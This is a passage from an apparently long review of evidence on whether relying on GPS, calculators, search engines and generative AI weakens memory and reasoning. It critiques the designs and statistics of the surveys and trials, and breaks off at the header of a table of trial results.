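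In *Assessing the Effect of a Visual Navigational System on Route-Learning* (Heft, Schwimmer and Edmunds, 2021), 21 students wearing virtual-reality headsets drove through a large simulated city, all with the same amount of exposure. Ten randomly chosen students followed a GPS display, while the other eleven heard brief spoken directions just before each turn. After a ten-minute break, everyone drove the same route without help. The GPS group chose correctly at 71% of intersections and the other group at 84%.

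Random assignment makes selection an unlikely explanation for a gap of this size, even with so few students. But both groups had guidance the first time, so the experiment compares two kinds of help and has no unaided group. Heft and colleagues think looking at the display drew attention away from the road.

Neither experiment shows that GPS weakens navigation in general. The students who used GPS learned less about one route, but they might have learned the next route well without it. To show a general loss of skill, researchers would have to test long-term GPS users somewhere new.

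The two findings could still be connected. A driver who learns a little less on every journey may know her own city poorly after ten years, and she will also have had less practice at learning new places. Her poor knowledge of the city would follow fairly directly from these experiments. Whether she would also become worse at learning new places depends on how much practice a person needs to keep that skill, which an hour-long experiment can't measure.

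Fajnerová, Greguš and colleagues (2018) came closer to testing it in *Could Prolonged Usage of GPS Navigation Implemented in Augmented Reality Smart Glasses*. For three months, 17 people navigated with GPS on smart glasses, while 16 others walked around without GPS. Both groups explored a virtual city before and after the three months. When they had to find their way without a map, the glasses had no significant effect on how directly they travelled or how accurately they pointed.

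This is weak evidence of safety. The researchers assigned people partly by their willingness to wear the glasses, not at random, and a study with 33 people would usually miss a moderate effect. The glasses also kept breaking down, and the average participant logged only about 15 hours of walking or cycling with the glasses on and GPS running, which is too little to test long-term reliance well.

### London's trainee taxi drivers

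To get a licence, a London taxi driver must learn the layout of about 25,000 streets and the locations of thousands of places, which usually takes three to four years. Earlier brain scans had shown that qualified drivers had more grey matter than other people at the back of the hippocampus, a region important for spatial memory. The training may have caused this difference, or people with such brains may have been more likely to become taxi drivers.

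In *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, Woollett and Maguire (2011) therefore scanned and tested 79 trainees before they learned the streets, along with 31 people who were not training. Three to four years later, they retested 39 trainees who had qualified, 20 who had failed or given up, and all 31 controls. At the start, the three groups did not differ significantly in intelligence, memory or brain structure. By the end, grey matter at the back of the hippocampus had increased in the trainees who qualified, but not in the other two groups.

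The measurements from before training are evidence against the idea that successful trainees already had a larger hippocampus, but subtler selection is still possible. Those who qualified had trained for about 35 hours a week and those who failed for about 17, and nobody had assigned those hours. Trainees who gave up mostly blamed time, money or family, but Woollett and Maguire suspect that some found the memorising too hard. They also suggest that those who qualified may have had brains that respond more to training, which a test before training wouldn't detect.

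The trainees' gains also seem to have been fairly specific to London, rather than a general improvement in learning new places. Both groups of trainees became better than the controls at judging how close London landmarks are to each other. But those who qualified did worse than the controls at redrawing a complicated figure from memory after half an hour.

A gain from intensive training also doesn't show that ordinary drivers lose anything by using GPS. The closest evidence is from earlier comparisons that Woollett and Maguire cite, in which retired taxi drivers showed the opposite pattern in the hippocampus and in memory. This suggests that the changes may fade when drivers stop needing the knowledge, but those studies did not follow the same people into retirement.

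An equivalent study of GPS would start with people who have hardly used it, such as teenagers about to learn to drive. Researchers would test how well they learn an unfamiliar place without help, rather than ask them to rate themselves. They would then randomly assign some to use turn-by-turn directions and others to plan with a map, and check phone logs to see what each person did. After several years, researchers would test how well everyone finds their way unaided in another unfamiliar place. They would also test people in their own town, to separate poor knowledge of familiar streets from a weaker ability to learn new ones.

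If researchers could not assign people at random, they could copy the taxi study and let people choose. They would need to test everyone each year to see whether poor scores come before or after heavy GPS use. Either version would need many more people than the Montreal follow-up. Topete and colleagues calculated that a study needs 191 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20, about the size of the Montreal correlations. If three-quarters of the participants dropped out, as they did in Montreal, researchers would have to recruit more than 700.

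## Calculators and internet search

The US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics first endorsed calculators in 1974. Critics feared that children who got their answers from calculators would never learn how numbers work, much the same worry people now have about chatbots. Researchers have since run national surveys of calculator use and dozens of classroom studies in which someone other than the pupil decided who got a calculator. The survey and classroom results seem to conflict, at least for young children.

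### Who uses calculators in class

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils and asks them and their teachers about their lessons. The 2000 edition of Brookings' *The Brown Center Report on American Education* set out the maths scores of fourth graders, who are mostly nine or ten years old, from the 1996 tests:

| Calculator use in class | Average score, going by pupils' answers | Average score, going by teachers' answers |
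|---|---|---|
| Never | 232 | 219 |
| Once or twice a month | 241 | 224 |
| Once or twice a week | 227 | 229 |
| Every day | 209 | 228 |

Pupils who said they used a calculator daily scored 23 points lower than those who said they never used one. The gap was 25 points in 2000, and the Center for Education Reform, an American advocacy group, treated it as clear evidence of calculators' effect on young children. In 2009, fourth graders who always used a calculator in maths tests averaged 208, compared with 242 for those who never did, according to the Nation's Report Card's *Classroom Context*.

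Brookings drew no causal conclusion, because low achievement could just as easily lead to calculator use as result from it. It gives the example of a teacher who has to cover percentages but finds on the first day of school that her pupils can't add, so she hands out calculators. The teacher makes the choice here, so the pupils' own confidence or willingness to make an effort need not affect it. Daily use was also much more common among Black pupils (50%) and Hispanic pupils (44%) than among white pupils (27%), so it was correlated with any other differences between those children's schools and homes.

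The teachers' answers make a large harmful effect less likely. Suppose that in every class the weaker half of the pupils use a calculator daily and score 210, while the stronger half rarely use one and score 240. Grouping the scores by pupils' answers gives a gap of 30 points. But every class averages 225, so grouping them by teachers' answers gives no gap, however much calculator use each teacher reports. Both columns of the table could therefore arise because weaker pupils use calculators more than their classmates do. If daily use did serious harm, classes with more of it should have had lower averages, unless their pupils were stronger to begin with.

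The teachers' answers are a crude measure, though. Only about 5% of teachers reported daily use, compared with 33% of pupils. Brookings suggests that teachers may have counted use in whole-class lessons, while pupils may have counted anything they did at their desks, including games. Some nine-year-olds may also have misread the question, and weaker pupils were probably more likely to do so.

Among older pupils the pattern reverses. CBS News reported that in the 2000 tests daily users had the highest scores in eighth and twelfth grade. Lott (2002), then president of the teachers' council, added that eighth graders whose teachers let them use calculators without restriction outscored those whose teachers restricted them. If the fourth-grade gap were proof of harm, these results would be proof of benefit. It is more likely that different kinds of pupils use calculators heavily in different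 grades. In fourth grade they may be children who are behind and use a calculator as a remedy, while in twelfth grade they are probably taking the most advanced courses.

NAEP also provides calculators for part of the test, so its scores partly reflect performance with a calculator. In one question for fourth graders, a driver has covered 849 miles of a 1,723-mile trip, and pupils must work out how many miles are left. A pupil with a calculator only needs to know to subtract.

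An international survey from 1994–95, the Third International Mathematics and Science Study (TIMSS), shows how much depends on who gets the calculators. Brookings lists the fourth-grade results for twelve countries. These are six of them:

| Country | Pupils who never used calculators in maths lessons | Their average score | Average score of pupils who used them in some lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
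| England | 15% | 510 | 524 |
| Australia | 25% | 545 | 556 |
| United States | 34% | 534 | 565 |
| Norway | 89% | 510 | 498 |
| Korea | 93% | 616 | 579 |
| Singapore | 96% | 634 | 511 |

In all six of the countries on the full list where calculators were common, pupils who used them in some lessons scored higher than pupils who never did. In five of the six where calculators were rare, the occasional users scored lower, by 123 points in Singapore (the Netherlands was the exception). This difference more plausibly reflects which pupils get calculators than calculators helping English children and harming Singaporean ones. A school system that hardly uses calculators may give them to a few unusual children, perhaps those with the greatest difficulties. The small group who used calculators in most lessons usually scored lowest of all, which could be because teachers give them to struggling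 pupils, or because heavy use does harm and light use doesn't.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this survey. Brookings stresses that most pupils in Japan, Korea and Singapore, which had the highest scores, never used calculators in class. A critic quoted in Tes, a British magazine for teachers, pointed out that calculator users did best in well over half the countries. Both are right, but neither fact is much evidence of how calculators affect scores. Norwegian pupils also hardly used calculators, and they scored about 100 points lower than the Koreans.

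National trends don't settle the question either. Lott was reassured by a separate NAEP test that bars calculators, on which 9- and 13-year-olds improved between 1973 and 1996 as calculators spread. But on the same test, 17-year-olds' share of correct answers to three fraction questions fell from 76% to 63% between 1990 and 1996. Curricula, teachers and pupils all changed over those years, so a trend in either direction could have many causes.

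### When researchers assign the calculator

*Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (Hembree, 1984) combined 529 effects from 79 research reports, most of them doctoral dissertations. The studies compared pupils who used calculators with pupils who learned the same material without them, mainly in grades three to nine. Hembree and his supervisor, Donald Dessart, published the results in 1986.

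Hembree separated tests that allowed calculators from tests that did not, because only the second kind can show whether learning with a calculator has weakened paper-and-pencil skill. On tests that allowed calculators, which measure what pupils can do with the tool, pupils of low and average ability who had learned with one did better at both computation and problem solving, though the gain in computation is to be expected. On tests without calculators, average pupils who had used them in learning did slightly better in most grades than those who had not, and pupils of low or high ability did about as well as their counterparts.

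The exception was fourth grade, where sustained calculator use appeared to damage average pupils' basic skills. This could be due to chance, because Hembree split the results by grade, ability, type of skill and type of test, and so many comparisons usually produce a few odd results. The effect could also be real, since children of that age are still learning to multiply and divide on paper, and a calculator replaces the practice they need. The reviews contain little evidence on younger children, who might be more vulnerable.

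*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Calculators on Students' Achievement and Attitude Levels* (Ellington, 2003) combined 54 studies. Pupils' computation and problem solving improved when calculators were part of both teaching and testing. When the tests excluded calculators, the results were mixed, but Ellington found no case of calculators hindering skill development. Brookings describes another review, by Brian Smith in 1997, which found positive effects in 24 studies. Few of those studies covered fourth grade or below, and none of these few examined how children learn to compute, so the review could hardly have detected harm to that learning, which critics feared most.

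A small experiment with third graders gives some reason to take the fourth-grade exception seriously. Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Alexander Kmicikewycz had children spend one class period on multiplication problems, either working out the answers themselves or reading them off a calculator. Vanderbilt University (2008) reported that children who knew few multiplication facts did better on later tests if they had worked out the answers. The calculator neither helped nor harmed children who already knew some. Working out the answers may also have helped with problems that the children had not practised.

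That result fits a failure to learn a skill better than the loss of one. A child who already knows that 7 × 8 is 56 loses nothing by reading it from a screen, but one who doesn't know it misses a chance to learn it. The result also suggests that selection and harm could reinforce each other in the surveys. If teachers give calculators to the children who are furthest behind, those may also be the children whom calculators hold back. Part of the fourth-grade gap could then be an effect of calculator use, though we can't tell from the gap how large a part.

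The reassuring averages may not be fully reliable. According to Brookings, most of the calculator studies lasted only a few weeks and did too little to make the groups comparable. In some, researchers trained only the teachers of the calculator classes, so better teaching may have hidden some harm caused by the calculators.

It is also unclear how many of the studies were truly randomised, because researchers often assigned whole classes rather than individual pupils. In *Effectiveness of using hand-held calculators for learning decimal quantities*, 175 sixth graders took part for 25 days, in three classes at each of two schools. At each school, one class was chosen at random to use only pencil and paper, while the other two used calculators. There were only nine possible combinations of pencil-and-paper classes, so even if calculators made no difference, there would be a one-in-nine chance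 that the pencil-and-paper class came last at both schools. A good teacher or a disruptive pupil can affect a whole class, and random assignment can't balance out such differences with so few classes.

The National Mathematics Advisory Panel's *Final Report* (2008), a review for the American government, found only 11 calculator studies that met the panel's standards, and just one was less than 20 years old. Some of the 11 may not have been randomised trials, since a study can be rigorous without being randomised. The studies found little or no effect on calculation, problem solving or understanding over periods of up to a year. The panel warned that they could not be used to judge the effects of years of calculator use from an early age, which nobody had studied adequately.

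The pupils in Hembree's studies also used calculators alongside traditional teaching, so they still learned arithmetic, unlike a child who has a machine do all her homework. The Education Endowment Foundation similarly advises British schools, in *EEF publishes new review of evidence on Maths teaching*, to have primary pupils use calculators regularly but not every day, and to show them how to estimate an answer before they work it out on the machine. A pupil who expects roughly 900 miles will notice when the screen shows 2,572 because she pressed plus instead of minus.

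### Saving and forgetting

Search engines raise a different worry, because they replace remembering rather than calculating. The best-known study is *Google Effects on Memory* by Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner (2011), which reported four experiments with university students. Three were about saving information on a computer, but none had the students search for anything.

In one experiment, students typed 40 trivia statements into a computer, such as that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. The researchers told some students that the computer would save the statements and others that it would erase them. They also told some students in each group to try to remember the statements. Everyone then wrote down as many as they could without the computer. Students who believed the computer had saved the statements recalled fewer than those who believed it had erased them, and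 the instruction to remember made little difference.

In another experiment, students typed statements and, after each one, saw a message that the computer had erased it, saved it, or saved it in a particular folder. They later recognised the erased statements somewhat better than the saved ones. Every student saw all three kinds of message, so differences between heavy and light computer users can't explain the result.

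In the last saving experiment, the computer put every statement into one of a handful of folders with generic names such as "facts" and "data". Students recalled 49% of the folders but only 23% of the statements, which Sparrow and colleagues interpreted as remembering where to find information instead of the information itself. The comparison isn't quite fair, because students were given the topic when asked about a folder (for instance, where the statement about the ostrich was) and could guess from a short list if they had forgotten. To recall the statements, they had to produce whole sentences with no hint.

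The remaining experiment tested whether hard questions make people think of computers. Students answered easy or hard trivia questions and then named the colours in which various words appeared. After hard questions, they were slower to name the colour of computer words such as "Google" than of other words. A word already on someone's mind tends to distract them from its colour, so Sparrow and colleagues concluded that people who don't know an answer think of looking it up.

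This experiment failed to replicate. In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Science Experiments in Nature and Science* (2018), Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated one experiment from each of 21 papers, usually with far more participants than the original. They found a significant effect in the original direction for 13 papers, but not for this one. Guido Hesselmann also found no conclusive evidence for the effect in 2020. Camerer and colleagues did not test whether saving leads to forgetting, although people sometimes cite the failed replication as if it had refuted the whole original paper.

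In *Saved Information Is Remembered Less Well Than Deleted Information, If the Saving Process Is Perceived as Reliable* (2021), Joel Schooler and Benjamin Storm found that people remembered saved statements less well than deleted ones only if they had first practiced with the system and seen that they could get saved information back. Without that experience, saving made no clear difference. So the original finding seems to hold, but under narrower conditions than its fame suggests.

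The role of trust makes it unlikely that saving simply damages memory. People seem to put less effort into remembering what they expect to have later, which is sensible as long as the file is still there. An earlier experiment by Storm and Sean Stone, *Saving-Enhanced Memory* (2015), found that saving can also help memory. People studied two lists of words in turn and remembered the second better if they had saved the first before moving on. Like the forgetting, this benefit depended on saving being reliable.

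These experiments show that people can remember a fact less well when they believe it is saved somewhere. They don't show that anyone's memory got worse in general, because nobody tested how well the participants learned new material that they knew they could not save.

### Mistaking the internet's knowledge for one's own

Searching may also affect how much people think they know. In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil asked people to explain things like how a zip works. They randomly assigned some to look up the explanation online and others to use no outside source. Everyone then rated how well they could answer questions on unrelated topics, such as why there are more Atlantic hurricanes in late summer. The people who had searched gave themselves higher ratings, even though their searches hadn't covered those topics.

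Fisher and colleagues went on to test other possible causes of the effect. Searchers still rated themselves higher when the other group received the same text without having to look for it, so the difference did not come from reading better explanations. In case searchers thought the question was about what they could find online, the researchers asked people to choose a picture of how active their brain would be while answering, and searchers chose more active brains. Searching did not raise people's ratings on questions about their own lives, which the internet can't answer, so it had not made them more confident about everything. The effect appeared even when the search failed to turn up an answer.

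The ratings did not show how far people misjudged themselves, because nobody had to answer the hurricane question. Adrian Ward came closer to measuring this in *People Mistake the Internet's Knowledge for Their Own* (2021). People who had used Google on a quiz predicted higher scores on a later quiz without it than people who had relied on their own knowledge, but they did not score higher.

Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Answers at Your Fingertips* (2015), Amanda Ferguson, David McLean and Evan Risko found that people answering general knowledge questions said they didn't know more often if they had internet access and could then look up the answer. Access to a search engine may make people more cautious about what they know, while having just used one makes them feel cleverer. The two experiments also asked for different things, since people risk nothing by rating themselves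 highly but have little reason to guess when they can look up the answer.

If searching does raise confidence, it could hide that low confidence is one reason people rely on tools. People who doubt their memory set more reminders, but if relying on tools then makes them more confident, heavy and light users may look equally confident when surveyed. Overconfidence could also make people less likely to check an answer, although none of these studies tested whether people accept more wrong answers after a search.

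Researchers can also easily overstate the effects of search when they combine very different studies. Chen Gong and Yang Yang's *Google Effects on Memory: A Meta-Analytical Review* (2024) pools experiments that assigned people to use or not use an aid with studies that asked people about their own internet habits. It reports a link between heavy searching and poorer memory, which is stronger for people who search on phones and for those who know less about the topic. The experiments can support a causal claim, but only about memory for one set of facts in a single session. The questionnaires cover years of ordinary use, but people with poor memories have more reason to search, so the link may not mean that searching harms memory. Averaging the two kinds of study doesn't show how much searching weakens memory or how much poor memory leads people to search. The pooled correlation between GPS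 use and knowledge of an environment had the same problem.

Comparisons between phone and computer users, or between novices and people with more knowledge, have the same problem. People were not assigned their prior knowledge, and those who search mostly on a phone may differ in age, income and patience from those who use a computer. One way to separate these influences is to require some people to use an aid, forbid others from using it and let the rest choose.

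None of this research on calculators or search shows that reliance causes a general decline in reasoning. The experiments mostly tested what people had relied on a tool for, such as a multiplication fact or a sentence about an ostrich, and the results varied with the learner's knowledge, the tool's reliability and whether people could use the tool during the test. To find a general decline, researchers would have to test people on a different kind of problem. Testing third graders on multiplication problems they had not practised only partly did this, because the skill was still multiplication.

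## Surveys that link AI use to weaker thinking

Surveys of AI users usually ask about critical thinking in general rather than one skill such as multiplication, so they address the public worry more directly than the calculator and search experiments do. *AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) surveyed 666 people in the UK. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) asked 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week about 936 tasks they had done with it. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. None of the three surveys tested participants' reasoning.

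| Survey | What people reported about AI | What they reported about thinking | Main result | Causal wording? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerlich | How often they use AI tools | Habits such as checking sources | Correlation of −0.49 or −0.68 (the paper prints both) | Mostly |
| Lee and colleagues | How confident they were that AI could do a task | Whether they had thought critically during the task | Each extra point of confidence in AI went with half the odds of critical thinking | No |
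| Choudhuri and colleagues | Trust in AI and routine use of it | Reflection, need for understanding and critical thinking | Standardised coefficients for AI use of −0.66, −0.21 and −0.41 | Mixed |

### What the questions measured

Gerlich's published questionnaire asks, for example, how often people evaluate their sources and how confident they are that they can spot fake news. It contains no problems to solve. However, Gerlich writes that his questions drew partly on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, which does contain such problems, and The Decoder's *Frequent AI use linked to lower critical thinking scores, research shows* accordingly reported that heavy users did worse on tests.

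Four of the eight critical thinking questions are about AI itself, such as whether people question the assumptions behind AI tools' answers. People who distrust AI will probably say they question these assumptions, and they will probably also use AI less. That would produce a negative correlation between AI use and critical thinking scores even if they reason no better than anyone else.

The paper also has problems with its numbers. Gerlich gives two correlations between AI use and critical thinking without explaining why. The smaller one may come from a single question, since the text gives −0.494 for how often people evaluate sources. It also fits the rest of the paper better. The larger one, −0.68, would mean that AI use alone accounts for 46% of the variation in critical thinking, but Gerlich's regression accounts for only 24%, even though it includes AI use and seven other terms.

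Gerlich also cites a table as evidence that critical thinking differs between levels of AI use, but the table doesn't include AI use. The table's education figures match those from his analysis of a different question, about how often people do things that require deep thought. In *Correction*, Gerlich (2025) replaced a table he had printed twice but addressed neither problem.

He recruited people through social media, and 48% of them had a doctorate, so they are not representative of the British public. He writes that AI use has a "detrimental effect" on critical thinking, although he acknowledges in his conclusion that experiments could provide the causal evidence.

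Lee and colleagues state that their analysis does not establish causation. Their participants said they had thought critically in 555 of 936 tasks, or 59%. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that AI could do each task. The regression coefficient for this rating was −0.69, so each extra point went with about half the odds of critical thinking. Starting from a 59% chance of thinking critically, halving the odds corresponds to a chance of about 42%. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task went with about 30% higher odds of critical thinking.

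These figures describe what people did during a task, not what they can do. Thinking less may also have been reasonable. If AI is good at making an email sound professional, people will be confident in it and see little reason to think hard about the result. Lee and colleagues adjusted for three broad types of task but did not measure how difficult each task was, so easy tasks could explain some of the link.

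Their participants' comments also show signs of selection. Some accepted the AI's answer because they doubted their own ability, for instance to write a legal letter. A sales representative with a daily quota said they had little time to think about the result. People who generally reflect on their work were also more likely to report critical thinking, and they may well have had that habit before they used AI.

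Fortune (2025) reported that the survey had linked relying too much on AI tools to weaker critical thinking. But all the participants used AI every week, and Lee and colleagues did not compare heavy users with light ones. They do warn that automation can leave people "atrophied and unprepared", but they are paraphrasing an argument Lisanne Bainbridge made in 1983, not reporting a finding of the survey.

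### Which way the arrows point

Gerlich argues that AI use weakens critical thinking partly because people offload more. He supports this with a mediation analysis, which tries to show how much of a link between two things runs through a third. It takes three steps:

1. Predict critical thinking from AI use alone. This gives the total effect, which was −0.42.
2. Predict offloading from AI use. Call the coefficient a.
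3. Predict critical thinking from offloading and AI use together. Call the coefficient for offloading b. The coefficient for AI use is the direct effect, which was −0.17.

The indirect effect, a × b, was −0.25. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, so offloading accounts for about 60% of the link.

The word "effect" is misleading here, because each step of the analysis only predicts one set of answers from another. The analysis can also be run in reverse. Gerlich's summary gives correlations of 0.72 between AI use and offloading, −0.75 between offloading and critical thinking, and −0.68 between AI use and critical thinking. With these, offloading accounts for 57% of the link between AI use and critical thinking if the analysis starts from AI use, and 53% if it starts from critical thinking. So the data support Gerlich's explanation about as well as they support the reverse,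 that weak thinkers offload more and therefore use more AI.

Choudhuri and colleagues used a structural equation model, which analyzes many such links at once. Researchers first combine the answers to several questions into a score for each trait, giving more weight to the questions that reflect it best. They then draw a path diagram, with arrows from supposed causes to supposed effects, and software estimates the strength of each arrow. Finally, they compare the correlations that the diagram implies with those in the data.

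In this survey's model, trust in AI affects AI use, which in turn affects reflection, need for understanding and critical thinking. The coefficient for the effect of AI use on reflection is −0.66, so a student whose AI use is one standard deviation above average should score about 0.66 standard deviations below average on reflection.

Comparing the diagram with the data can expose a bad diagram, but often can't show which way the arrows should point. Suppose AI use and offloading correlate 0.5, offloading and good thinking correlate −0.6, and AI use and good thinking correlate −0.30. Three different diagrams fit perfectly:

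| Diagram | Implied correlation between AI use and thinking | Would less AI use improve thinking? |
|---|---|---|
| AI use → offloading → thinking | 0.5 × −0.6 = −0.30 | Yes |
| Thinking → offloading → AI use | −0.6 × 0.5 = −0.30 | No |
| AI use ← offloading → thinking | 0.5 × −0.6 = −0.30 | No |

Choudhuri and colleagues conclude from their model's good fit that it is well specified. They also conclude that trust affects reflection entirely through AI use. If so, the correlation between trust and reflection should be about equal to the correlation between trust and use multiplied by the correlation between use and reflection. They estimate how large these correlations would be, ignoring the sign, if the questions measured each trait perfectly. The estimates are 0.725 for trust and use and 0.806 for use and reflection, which multiply to 0.58. But the estimate for trust and reflection is 0.843,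 so the two are probably also connected in some other way.

The proposed effect on need for understanding is especially doubtful, because Choudhuri and colleagues describe this trait as a stable difference between people. Kong and colleagues measured a similar trait, need for cognition, but treated it as a cause of problematic AI use rather than a result of it.

Choudhuri and colleagues say they report associations rather than causation. Yet they also describe AI's effects on students and suggest a "cognitive debt cycle", in which routine use weakens students' habits of thought, which makes them rely on AI more. That may happen, but researchers can't detect a cycle by surveying each participant only once.

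A reviewer of *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content Empowers College Students’ Critical Thinking Skills* wondered whether the students' own characteristics explained its results, and suggested that a structural equation model could have answered this. That was too much to expect, because such a model could have adjusted only for characteristics that the researchers had measured.

### Traits that nobody measured

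A partial correlation shows how strongly two things correlate among people with the same level of a third. If x is AI use, y is thinking and z is some other trait, then:

partial correlation of x and y = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) ÷ √((1 − r_xz²) × (1 − r_yz²))

Suppose AI use and thinking scores correlate at −0.30, and enjoyment of hard thinking correlates at −0.5 with AI use and 0.6 with thinking scores. The numerator of the partial correlation, which controls for enjoyment, is then −0.30 − (−0.5 × 0.6) = 0. Among people who enjoy hard thinking equally, heavy AI users therefore think no worse on average than light users. Researchers who didn't measure enjoyment would find only the −0.30 correlation.

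A partial correlation of zero doesn't prove selection, though. Adjusting for offloading would bring the correlation to zero in all three diagrams above, including the first, where AI use does weaken thinking.

If the same trait z were behind Gerlich's correlation of −0.49, it would explain only part of it:

(−0.49 + 0.30) ÷ √(0.75 × 0.64) = −0.27

Using Gerlich's other figure, −0.68, the result is −0.55. To explain the whole −0.49, a single trait would need correlations of about 0.7 in size with both AI use and thinking, which would be high for one trait. Several traits with weaker correlations, such as age, ability and workload, could together explain it. For instance, Gerlich found that younger people used AI more and scored lower, and they may have had less practice at evaluating sources.

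Gerlich reports that education correlates −0.34 with AI use and 0.34 with critical thinking. Adjusting for education using these figures changes the correlation between AI use and critical thinking from −0.49 to −0.42, so education explains little of the link, at least by this measure. But a person's highest degree is a crude measure of how well they reason, especially in a group where almost half have a doctorate.

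### One person answering every question

These correlations are also suspiciously large. In the review of GPS studies, GPS use correlated only −0.18 with knowledge of an environment, which researchers generally measured with tests. The correlations may be larger in the AI surveys partly because people described both their AI use and their thinking in one sitting. Anything that affects how they describe themselves can then affect both answers.

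Someone who likes to see herself as an independent thinker may understate how much she uses AI and overstate how carefully she checks things. Publicity about AI's harms may have a similar effect. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) reports that more American students now believe AI harms critical thinking. A heavy user who believes this may rate her own thinking lower, whether or not it has changed. But a tendency to agree with any statement would hide a negative link, because people who have it will report both more AI use and more critical thinking.

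Even a modest bias in self-reports can matter. Suppose people's self-image correlates −0.44 with the AI use they report and 0.44 with the critical thinking they report. That alone produces a correlation of about −0.19 between reported AI use and reported critical thinking. Enjoyment of thinking produced −0.30 in the earlier example, and if self-image is unrelated to it, the two together produce −0.49. These numbers are invented, but they show that Gerlich's smaller correlation could arise without any harm from AI.

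Choudhuri and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and concluded that it was not a concern, because a single factor could account for at most 26.6% of the variation in students' answers, well below the usual limit of 50%. This result isn't very reassuring, because the self-image in the example accounts for only about 19% of the variation in each score.

### Asking the same people again

Researchers can learn more by measuring both AI use and thinking several times. In a cross-lagged panel model, they predict each person's later thinking from her earlier thinking and earlier AI use, and her later AI use from the same two measurements:

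later thinking = a × earlier thinking + b × earlier AI use

later AI use = c × earlier AI use + d × earlier thinking

If b is negative, heavy users did worse later than light users who had started with the same score. If d is negative, weak thinkers went on to use more AI than strong thinkers who had started with the same level of use. Surveying the same people more than once gives a separate estimate for each direction, which a single survey can't do.

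But both estimates can be wrong when people have lasting differences. Suppose AI use and thinking don't affect each other at all. In each, 60% of the variation comes from stable differences between people and the rest from good and bad days, and the stable parts correlate −0.5. Then AI use and thinking correlate 0.6 × −0.5 = −0.30 in every survey, and each person's thinking scores correlate 0.6 from one survey to the next. The model would estimate:

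b = (−0.30 − 0.6 × −0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30²) = −0.13

By symmetry, d is also −0.13. A researcher might conclude that AI use and weak thinking reinforce each other, even though neither affects the other. This happens because one test score is an imperfect measure of how well a person usually thinks, and the person's AI use gives further information about it.

A random-intercept cross-lagged model avoids this mistake by comparing people with themselves. It estimates each person's usual level of AI use and thinking, which normally takes at least three surveys, then tests whether a student who used more AI than usual in October did worse than usual in December. Lv, Zhou and Ren (2025) used such a model to study how critical thinking and school achievement affect each other in 160 fourth graders over three years. The model let them separate stable differences between children from changes within each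 child, according to PsyPost's *Critical thinking and academic achievement reinforce each other over time*.

The model can't rule out a change, such as a harder course, that both raises a student's AI use and lowers her later scores. It can also miss slow harm. If five years of reliance had weakened her reasoning before the first survey, the model would treat that loss as part of her usual level.

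*Three-wave cross-lagged model on the correlations between critical thinking skills* (Xiaolei and Teng, 2024) applied a cross-lagged model to data from 204 people learning English as a foreign language. Participants took a critical thinking test, completed a writing task, and answered a questionnaire on how well they direct their own learning. Critical thinking and self-directed learning each predicted the other over time. Both skills were linked to AI-assisted writing in only one direction, apparently from the skills to the writing.

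That fits the view that thinking skills shape how people use AI. But the writing task seems to have measured how people write with AI, not how much work they hand over to it, so the study is weak evidence on whether heavy reliance does harm. Larger panels that measure both reliance and reasoning would be more useful. *The impact of generative AI on critical thinking skills*, a review of 68 papers, lists multi-wave studies among its priorities for future research.

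### What surveys offer that trials lack

Surveys can describe how people use AI when something is at stake. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, a nurse checked an AI-written pamphlet for diabetic patients against her hospital's guidelines. A pharmacist double-checked her professional development records because she might face suspension if they were wrong. Such consequences would be hard to reproduce in a laboratory, and people may check AI's work less when a mistake has no consequences for them.

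Surveys can also reach people who have relied on AI for years, whereas a new trial would have to run for years to match that exposure. They can cover many kinds of people, too. Gerlich's participants ranged from 17-year-olds to people over 55, and Lee and colleagues' included lawyers, teachers and traders. But a broad sample is not necessarily representative. About 72% of the workers in Lee and colleagues' survey were under 35.

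Surveys of British adults, office workers and American students all found links between AI use and weaker thinking, and chance is unlikely to have produced the same result in all three groups. However, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that Chinese undergraduates who considered AI more useful scored higher on critical thinking, although considering AI useful isn't the same as relying on it heavily.

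If years of relying on AI badly damaged reasoning, heavy users should describe themselves as weaker thinkers, unless they hadn't noticed the damage or had started out as stronger thinkers. Most of these surveys found such a link. This supports the causal explanation, since finding no link would have counted against it. But the same link would appear if weaker thinkers were more likely to rely on AI in the first place.

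## Trials that randomly assign access to AI

Trials that randomly assign access to AI avoid the selection bias that undermines surveys, but strong ones are still rare. A Stanford University repository held 1,686 papers on AI in education at the end of June 2026. Walker, Fesler and colleagues reviewed it in November 2026 and judged that 52 of those papers, about 3%, offered strong evidence of cause and effect.

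That number is growing quickly. In March, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) had found only 20. The November update covered 868 newer papers, of which 201 were randomised trials or designs that imitate them. A language model picked out 97 of these, and researchers read them and accepted 32. The model may have excluded some good studies.

### Trials that found harm

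In the best-known trial, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), about 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school practised maths problems and then took an exam without aids. Some practised with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answers, and the rest without AI. Pupils with the plain chatbot did 48% better than those without AI during practice but 17% worse on the exam. Pupils with the hint-giving version did 127% better during practice, and their exam scores were not detectably lower than those of pupils without AI.

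The 17% is a share of the score, so an average of 50 out of 100 would fall to about 41. Pupils with the hint-giving version got far more practice problems right than the pupils without AI, but apparently learned no more from the practice.

Grace Liu and colleagues ran three experiments with American adults recruited online. One group practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the other practised alone. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems.

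| Experiment | Practice | People analysed | Solved without AI (AI group / control) | Skipped (AI group / control) | Effect on solving, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
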